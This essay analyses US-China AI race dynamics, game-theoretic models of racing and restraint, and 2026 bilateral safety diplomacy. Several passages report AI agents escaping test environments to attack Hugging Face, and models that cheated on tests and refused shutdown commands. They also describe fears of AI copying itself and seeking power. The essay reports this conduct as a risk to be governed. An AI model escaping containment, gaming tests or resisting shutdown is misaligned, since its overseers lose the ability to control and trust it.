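Arbel and Tokson also argue that a country that speeds up may cause its rival to speed up too. Their main example is o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that spending more computation on each answer would bring new abilities, but nobody knew whether it would work on a large scale. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own.

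Knowledge leaks in other ways too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Researchers change employers, and companies train models on the outputs of rivals' models, a practice called distillation. Arbel and Tokson expect spying to matter more as the stakes rise, because they doubt that AI companies can keep out government hackers.

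Four months is quick, though, and matches the shortest lag Epoch AI has measured. Competitors also learned from o1 because OpenAI sold access to it. A government that wanted a decisive advantage would probably keep its best system secret, so its rival would have to steal the kind of information that DeepSeek could work out from a product launch. o1 and R1 are therefore good evidence about commercial competition but weaker evidence about the kind of race Aschenbrenner has in mind.

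Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies hardly spread to competitors. A few companies and countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process behind ASML's machines. They explain that these leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills learned on the job, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, online services and new recruits.

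The distinction is useful, but AI doesn't fall wholly on the leaky side, because frontier models run on chips made with those same lithography machines. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese companies can compete. Yet o1 works by using more computation on each answer, so it gave companies another use for chips as well as another idea to copy. A lead in ideas may last only months, but the United States is much further ahead in chips, and that lead could last for years.

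### Would self-improvement make a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson see only one possible route to a durable lead, recursive self-improvement, and they doubt that it would produce one. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, because developers already have to multiply their resources for each further improvement. They also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and they point out that China builds power stations and solar panels on a huge scale. Unless self-improvement is exponential, they write, the follower will catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves.

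Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast research grows and what the leader does with the advantage, not on whether growth is exponential. In the earlier example, both countries' research grows exponentially and the follower stays exactly six months behind, but the leader's advantage is 1.4-fold or 64-fold depending on the growth rate. Even a burst of growth that faded after a year could be decisive if the leader used it to cripple the other side's programme, but it would mean little if the leader just sold better software.

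Their point about shortages is stronger. If automated researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, their output can't double every month, however capable they are. But this doesn't clearly favour China, because the United States is stronger in chips and China in electricity. Self-improvement is therefore a serious reason to think that a short lead might matter. It is also a forecast, so a government that accepts more danger today because of it may gain nothing in return.

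### How fear of a race can start one

Even if neither country wants to dominate the other, each may race because it fears the other does. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. When one state arms itself for protection, its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms as well. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both spend more but end up less safe.

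AI is particularly prone to this because the same data centre can train a model to repair software flaws or to exploit them. Arbel and Tokson think American talk of a race makes the problem worse, since each announcement of a national effort to win gives Chinese officials a reason to begin their own. Both sides showed this kind of suspicion before the September talks, when each took warnings about AI for a trick to help the other. Changing the language would have a limited effect, however, because American companies would still compete with one another for customers and their models would still worry Beijing.

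### A game for two countries

A simple game shows where the two sides of this argument disagree. Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to be careful or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American number first.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
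| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or be careful, and each scores the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If China is careful, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round neither side can rely on the other's promise to be careful, because each would gain by breaking it.

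The game so far leaves out any danger from AI itself. Let *D* be the expected harm to each country from a disaster caused by racing, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. A 10 per cent chance of losing 20, for example, gives *D* = 2. A runaway system or an engineered disease could harm both countries whoever built it, so both lose *D* if either races.

| | China is careful | China races |
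|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 3, 3 | 1 − *D*, 4 − *D* |
| **United States races** | 4 − *D*, 1 − *D* | 2 − *D*, 2 − *D* |

When *D* is more than 1, racing against a careful rival brings less than 3, so a country does better to be careful too. If its rival races, it still does better to race, because the danger is there anyway and holding back would also leave it behind. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Katzke and Futerman think a contest to build superintelligence has this form. Graylin thinks the stag hunt fits commercial competition, while national security is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

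What a country should do in a stag hunt depends on how likely it thinks the other is to be careful. Call that chance *p*. Being careful gains *D* − 1 if the other country is careful too, and loses 1 if it races. On average, the gain is

*p*(*D* − 1) − (1 − *p*) = *pD* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/*D*. If *D* is 2, care pays when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. If *D* is 4, 25 per cent is enough. If *D* is only 1.1, a government needs to be 91 per cent sure.

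The dispute about racing is therefore largely about *D* and what each government believes the other will do. When Hegseth says that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment, he is in effect saying that *D* is small. Arbel and Tokson compare the race for superintelligence to collective suicide, which implies that *D* is enormous. They and Hegseth could agree about Chinese intentions and still recommend opposite policies. Two officials who both think that *D* is 2 could also recommend opposite policies if one put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 per cent and the other at 40.

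Both governments need to be worried to avoid a race. If Washington puts *D* at 4 and Beijing puts it at a half, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race as well. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a model built at RAND, an American research organisation. They expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each government knows the dangers and knows that the other does too.

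The decisive-advantage argument changes the numbers in the table. If lasting dominance is at stake, racing alone might bring 7 and being careful alone −2, not counting any disaster. The gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated are then four times as large, and care is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 4/*D*. A danger of 4, which previously justified care at 25 per cent confidence, is no longer enough at any level of confidence. If the same development that raised the prize also raised *D* to 16, the threshold would return to 25 per cent. It therefore matters whether Katzke and Futerman are right that the prize and the danger grow together.

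They also give an example in which racing makes sense for a government that cares only about its own country's survival. The US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. Building therefore looks safer. But an agreement that cut the risk from China to 5 per cent would make holding back look safer, even if some chance of cheating remained.

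### What the simple game leaves out

In the table the two countries are equal, whereas the real ones are not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a leader and a follower. Their countries either race, with a 15 per cent chance that a win ends in catastrophe, or pause for full safety. The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the countries are level, the winner takes everything and the better-equipped side is fairly sure to win, their formulas give these results:

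- When *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- When *C* is above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

A lead changes when each country will pause. If one country would have an 88 per cent chance of winning a straight race, it will pause once *C* passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The follower will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because a pause by the leader is its best chance to catch up. A longer American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, found that players who fell behind tended to take more risks, which fits this pattern. But its central findings came from exploratory analysis, and its players risked only their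 own winnings.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight. Roussel's paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 per cent figure is the team's own estimate, drawn from surveys of AI researchers. The model is more useful for showing that a ban could serve a selfish government's interests and that the follower is usually harder to persuade.

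Governments also choose more than once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, is possible only when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research. The companies race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

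Their model also shows why the kind of danger matters. Dangerous AI that already exists stays dangerous during a pause, until safety research catches up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers what happens if the danger never goes away. A government then compares the gain from its next AI model only with the *extra* danger of that model. It may even race longer when the existing danger is high, because it has less of a future to protect. Likewise, *D* in the table should include only the harm that racing adds. Evidence that today's AI models are dangerous is a reason for the two governments to slow down only if going further would increase the danger or stopping would reduce it.

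The table also favours racing by assuming that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more than 1 to the expected loss from disaster, being careful would be the best response even to a country that was already racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace makes the related argument that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

The table also treats each country as a single player, but American companies build the models, and their managers may get a larger share of the profit from speed than of the harm from a disaster. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than the next twenty. Both governments also have options between a sprint and a halt, such as letting development continue while requiring more tests.

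### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

An early model of AI competition shows that sharing more information can backfire, though it seems a natural step for the two governments if beliefs matter so much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

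Two numbers, *μ* and *e*, describe the contest. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, is how much each team minds losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. With two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows about capabilities | High enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Lower enmity, cutting corners matters more (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
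|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Its own and its rival's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when neither team knows its own strength or its rival's. A team in that position knows that cutting corners is dangerous but can't tell whether it would help it win. When both teams know everything, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is far ahead can take every precaution, while one that is barely ahead drops most of them to stay in front. Once teams know their own strength, learning their rival's as well raises the risk in the first column but lowers it in the second, because a weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength takes large risks. Less enmity always lowers the risk. Halving *e* in the first column, for example, reduces the risk under full information from 42 to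 23 per cent.

The United States and China can't go back to not knowing each other's capabilities, since companies on both sides publish their test scores. The result also depends on the teams choosing their precautions only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals can watch each other and respond, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A company that can work in secret for a few months can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts, so it has more to gain by cheating. The two governments will be dealing with each other for years, so their position is closer to this model. Knowing about each other's capabilities probably does them more good than harm, provided that they can react before a secret effort gets too far ahead.

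Knowing a rival's capabilities is also different from knowing its safety practices. Armstrong and colleagues vary only what teams know about capabilities. In the two-country game, the case for restraint depends on *p*, the chance that the other side is being careful. If American officials learned that Chinese developers tested their models for dangerous abilities and held back the ones that failed, *p* would rise and the case for American restraint would grow stronger, even if officials did not know which country had the better model. Learning that the developers skipped those tests would lower *p* and weaken the case, so openness about safety helps most when both sides are being careful.

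In practice, knowledge that makes AI safer is hard to separate from knowledge that makes it more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work could improve a rival's AI or expose sensitive technology. To prove that its safeguards prevent a model from hacking a power grid, for instance, a company might have to show how well the model hacks without them. Explaining how a test works reveals less than sharing the results, but then the other government has to take the results on trust.

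## On which AI risks do the two governments' aims overlap?

As rivals, the United States and China will both restrain their AI only if they fear the same disaster. Both have good reasons to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and to keep AI agents under control. Both also want to avoid a war that neither intends, although each is building weapons that act faster. Their aims overlap least on the harm that one country's AI could do to the other, because some of that harm would be deliberate.

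### What 44 documents show

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in what each side had published. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They took the government documents from a policy database and a report by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, and added company white papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people.

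The researchers went through the documents line by line and labelled 430 relevant passages with the risk or kind of rule each discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed in each category, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings.

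| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |
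| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two governments agree most on the least contentious subjects. No government gives up much by accepting that AI should be reliable. Dangerous abilities matter far more for talks between rivals, and there the two sides' aims overlap moderately, but they understood the problem differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much AI adds to what someone planning a chemical or biological attack could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass a content test by refusing to name a poison and still help a chemist with each step of making one.

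Siddiqui and colleagues found that both sides wanted to prevent the theft of model weights. But American documents had much more than Chinese ones on AI that copies itself, evades human oversight, or is used for mass persuasion. TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference in a later draft.

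These results are weaker evidence of the two governments' aims than they seem. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies and only 82 from the state or the Communist Party. So the study largely compares the White House with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. None of its risk categories covers military escalation. Published texts also reveal little about interests that governments keep secret, such as which foreign networks they hope to break into. The researchers caution that finding common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable.

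### What has changed since 2024

The American half of the comparison is out of date because many of its passages came from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded when he returned to office. Vice President Vance said in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues expected mostly the language to change, and expected export controls, work on technical standards and some willingness to talk to Beijing to survive. So far they have been largely right. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, but the office still tests models for dangerous abilities.

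China has moved the other way. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the second version, published in September 2025, sorted risks more finely and added principles for grading them. The third followed on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. The framework is guidance rather than law, but it is the best public evidence of the dangers Chinese officials now take seriously.

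TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting, the framework also recognises that advanced AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Two years earlier, Siddiqui and colleagues had found only "some evidence" of such worries in China.

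The Chinese list is also much longer than the American one. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, finds that it includes the catastrophic risks that concern Americans and adds threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. The analysis suggests that Americans worry about AI escaping human control, while the Chinese government worries about AI escaping the order of the state and society. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since the Chinese framework covers both concerns, but it explains why the two sides can mean different things by "control".

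### What Washington and Beijing want now

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He rejected "globalist regulation" and anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day, at the White House, he announced that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*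 (2026).

Trump had already set limits on what he would accept. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was leading by at least a year and perhaps two, CBS News reported. The measured lead is closer to half a year. If Trump plans around his own figure, Chinese models could develop dangerous capabilities well before he expects.

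Xi mainly stresses human control of AI. At the White House in September, he said that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to maintain that control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he asked the two sides to strengthen "communication and coordination" to address AI's safety risks.

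Beijing's position is that governments should regulate AI while developing it quickly. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The next day, the same spokesman called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). Xi and Trump agree on developing AI quickly, so a joint slowdown is unlikely for now, even though both governments talk about control.

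The two governments disagree about who should write the rules. Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation at the 2025 APEC summit (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*), and his foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play the main role. Trump will deal with Xi directly but rejects a global regulator. Beijing also accepts direct talks, so this disagreement needn't delay a bilateral agreement.

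China also wants poorer countries to have access to AI. In July, Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", offered to help developing countries and urged everyone to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Sharing AI this way would win China friends and customers, but it also makes it awkward for Beijing to tell its companies to withhold a model's weights.

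### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

The two governments' interests are probably closer on the risk of AI helping terrorists engineer a disease than on any other AI risk. Such a disease would spread across borders, and neither government would gain anything if a terrorist group learned to make one. Both countries have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so neither has an openly acknowledged programme to protect.

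Scientists have been quicker than officials to name the risks both countries share. Bessent has suggested biological weapons as a topic for later talks, but the most direct appeal came from a Track II meeting in London in April 2026. Scientists there, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, signed a statement asking governments to work together against the spread of AI-aided cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited skills could master some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories didn't speak for their governments, but the signatures of eminent Chinese scientists made it hard for Beijing to dismiss the warning as an American trick.

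Agreeing on hacking is harder because both governments do it. If an AI system found a flaw in software that runs hospitals in both countries, telling the manufacturer would protect patients everywhere, but spies on either side might prefer to keep the flaw to use themselves. The two governments could agree to keep AI hacking tools from criminals and still use them against each other. Even that agreement would be hard to enforce if either state hired criminals or imitated their methods.

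The two governments also have different stakes in open-weight models. A rule against releasing the weights of models with strong hacking abilities would mainly affect Chinese companies. Beijing would give up commercial influence abroad but gain some protection, because a criminal who downloads a Chinese model can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one.

Bessent overstated the American complaint in November when he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, so closed American models have done damage too.

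Mass surveillance is another likely source of friction, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A developer that wants to catch people planning an attack has to look at what they ask its models. In China, the same monitoring helps the state find political dissent, which would count as a threat given the framework's concern for ideology. If the two governments defined misuse broadly, American companies could end up helping Beijing censor. The governments could avoid this by limiting the definition to weapons and attacks on essential services.

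### Agents that escape control

A runaway AI agent can attack any system it can reach, regardless of who built the agent. Officials in both countries now describe this danger in similar terms. Outlook India reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems. Her description closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Three weeks later, Bessent said he hoped to work with China on protocols for escaped agents. Because both officials were discussing the same kind of event, their remarks are better evidence of a shared concern than a general statement about human control.

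The proposed precautions are also similar. According to OhmyNews, the framework's appendix on agents recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. American security engineers recommend much the same for ordinary software. The framework also discusses real cases in which models cheated on tests and refused shutdown commands. Beijing has begun to turn such advice into obligations, with agent rules in May and a mandatory standard in preparation. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts "largely agree" on AI's risks but differ on how to frame and prioritise them.

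Even so, both governments will find it hard to disclose a failure. A government that warned the other side about an escaped agent would reveal that a company had lost control, and perhaps how capable the agent was. A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The same self-improvement that worries TC260 might give one country a decisive lead, so the developers furthest ahead have the most reason to withhold information.

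### War by accident

Neither government wants a machine's mistake to start a war. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Under Bessent's account of the November summit, human control would also cover major conventional operations. In his own published words, Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control, and he did not mention the armed forces.

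Meanwhile the American military, like China's, is investing in AI to act faster. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and skills in the armed forces, Frudd notes, but Congress hasn't passed them.

Both governments want to prevent a war that neither intended, but this shared aim does not stop either from building weapons that would help it win a war. If an autonomous drone misread a manoeuvre near Taiwan and fired, both presidents would want time to find out what had happened before anyone fired back. But a week into a war, either might prefer to let its machines act without waiting for human approval.

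Neither government has published a rule saying which decisions need that delay. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working those out would reveal little about either side's weapons, so it could be easier than negotiating over the weapons themselves.

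### Danger from each other's models

In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical computer systems, according to Outlook India. Two months later Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" for much the same reason. Both favored a domestic response, with Chen asking for stronger security across China and Bessent wanting American laboratories to stay ahead.

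Some of this harm would affect both countries. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese port, American importers would suffer too. But intelligence agencies would also value a model's ability to break into the other country's networks. Both governments can want to prevent accidents and attacks by outsiders, but neither is likely to give up its own ability to attack just because the other feels threatened.

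Chips divide the two governments further. OhmyNews points out that the framework lists supply cuts caused by foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. Beijing therefore treats losing access to American chips as a safety problem, while Washington keeps the best chips from China to protect national security, a disagreement that exchanging testing methods will not settle.

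### Does Beijing want safety or chips?

Some Americans suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to win status or relief from chip controls. China certainly wants both. Xi used the 2024 meeting in Lima to attack American technology restrictions. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China needs to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's "best option" for doing so. In Business Standard's *Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade, fair growth, says Xi Jinping*, George Chen, the consultant who was in Shenzhen, says that China wants the world to see it as a partner in technology, in contrast to a more restrictive Washington. The suspicion is more plausible because the same two officials handle both AI and trade.

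The timing in May could also suggest a trade. Soon after the Beijing summit produced an agreement to talk about AI, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to roughly ten major buyers, according to CFR's *Beyond Taiwan a Decent Peace at the Trump Xi Summit*. But Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 had been scarce because China was trying to develop its own chips, according to Mint. Beijing may still want the more advanced chips that Washington refuses to sell.

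Beijing wants relief from the US chip controls but hasn't so far made it a condition of talks on AI. In Lima it accepted the nuclear statement even though Biden's team was urging the next administration to keep the controls. On 16 November 2026 Washington tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi met Trump three days later and still asked for closer coordination on AI safety.

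In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If China treats the AI dialogue the same way, it might suspend those talks too, when a channel for warnings is most useful.

The suspicion that Beijing is seeking status is harder to test, but it matters less, because a country can want credit for reducing a danger it also fears. Beijing published its framework in Chinese as well as English, and much of it is guidance for Chinese companies on building and running their own systems, which suggests it wasn't written just to impress foreigners. Status does make some promises more attractive than others, though, because a declaration signed by two presidents brings far more of it than a private warning that a Chinese model has failed.

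### Is American safety talk a way to hold China back?

Chinese officials and state media have the opposite suspicion, and Amodei's essay gave them grounds for it. He argued for slowing AI development but also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused him of wanting to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Amodei does want the United States to stay ahead, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that his proposals would restrain.

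But his proposals would restrain American companies too. He wants independent safety evaluators to work inside them and leading developers to coordinate on safety standards. If he cared only about holding China back, he could have asked for only the chip controls.

The suspicion that AI safety is an excuse for restricting China fits the Trump administration less well than it fits Amodei. Trump dismisses fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax". His administration justifies its chip rules mainly on national security grounds, and The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that justification for the November rule. The administration has tightened controls on China while talking less about AI safety than Biden did, so it doesn't need safety as an excuse.

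Bessent, who is in charge of the AI dialogue, however, sometimes treats the danger of Chinese models as a reason to race. Chinese officials who hear this may reasonably wonder whether he cares more about safety or about the race.

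## What can rivals do together without trusting each other?

Rival governments can compare safety methods and warn each other of accidents without much trust, because each gains something even if the other withholds a lot. Limits on AI development are harder, because a country that keeps to a limit loses ground if its rival secretly breaks it. Washington and Beijing have so far chosen the easier kind of cooperation, and most American proposals recommend starting there.

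### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects each government to make AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and to take the most important decisions at home. Talks between them would spread safety methods and show each side how well the other understands the dangers.

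Sheehan wouldn't take Chinese officials' word that they took a risk "very seriously", but he thinks a long conversation often shows whether the other side has put real work into a problem. An official who can't say what happens after a model fails a test probably hasn't overseen many tests. Such talks help Washington judge how careful Beijing is likely to be, a judgement that mattered a great deal in the simple game of racing and restraint, though they don't prove that Beijing will act on what it knows.

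Since safety methods can also make a rival's AI more capable, Sheehan weighs the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Let *H* be the harm Americans expect from accidents with Chinese models, and *K* the harm they expect from each 1 per cent gain in those models' capability. If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter less harm from accidents, sharing the technique benefits Americans when *H*/4 is greater than 2*K*, or when *H* is more than eight times *K*. An official who mainly fears accidents is therefore more likely to share it than one who mainly fears Chinese power, even if they agree completely about what the technique does.

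In practice nobody can measure safety that precisely, and an average can mislead. A 2 per cent gain in drafting emails matters much less than a 2 per cent gain in designing viruses. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their broad approach to testing instead.

Sheehan also thinks the United States can learn from China, which makes companies register and test their models and has experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. He wouldn't copy the system, much of which conflicts with American ideas of free speech, but he thinks parts of it are useful. Chinese safety research is growing too. An article in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

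Sheehan would walk away if Beijing only wanted to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. He argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that does it as a concession will do it badly. This is persuasive for research but less so for actions that outsiders can see. If Beijing grudgingly told a company to withhold a model's weights, the weights would still be unavailable. A better objection is that China could let its companies release weights again after a year, while the United States couldn't get back the chips it had already sold.

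Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient". Safety in parallel includes only the precautions that a country would take whatever its rival did, such as securing its own laboratories. It leaves out precautions that are worthwhile only if both countries take them, such as a long pause before training a more dangerous model. If AI starts to improve very quickly, those precautions may matter most.

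### An exchange or a negotiation?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) turn Sheehan's idea into an agenda in their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They propose that government specialists meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: hacking, weapons, and errors that could damage essential services. The two sides would not trade concessions. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control of these weapons, so the two governments negotiated only when and how to say so. Daniel Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, makes a similar case for joint research, incident reporting and testing, none of which requires the two countries to have similar laws.

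MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. By July about 150 organisations in 15 countries were using the model to strengthen their defences. None was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank.

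Their advice on open-weight models is less convincing. They would discuss making these models more secure but wouldn't press China to restrict them, because Beijing would see that as an attack on its companies. Yet any serious talk about testing before release raises the question of what a developer should do with a model that fails. American officials can ask this without demanding a ban, and their own country's companies would have to answer it too, since the Trump administration promotes American open models.

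Others want the governments to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to set red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until regular exchanges have rebuilt some trust, though they allow for urgent contact between meetings. The incident channel the governments agreed on in September is closer to this urgent contact than to Triolo's red lines.

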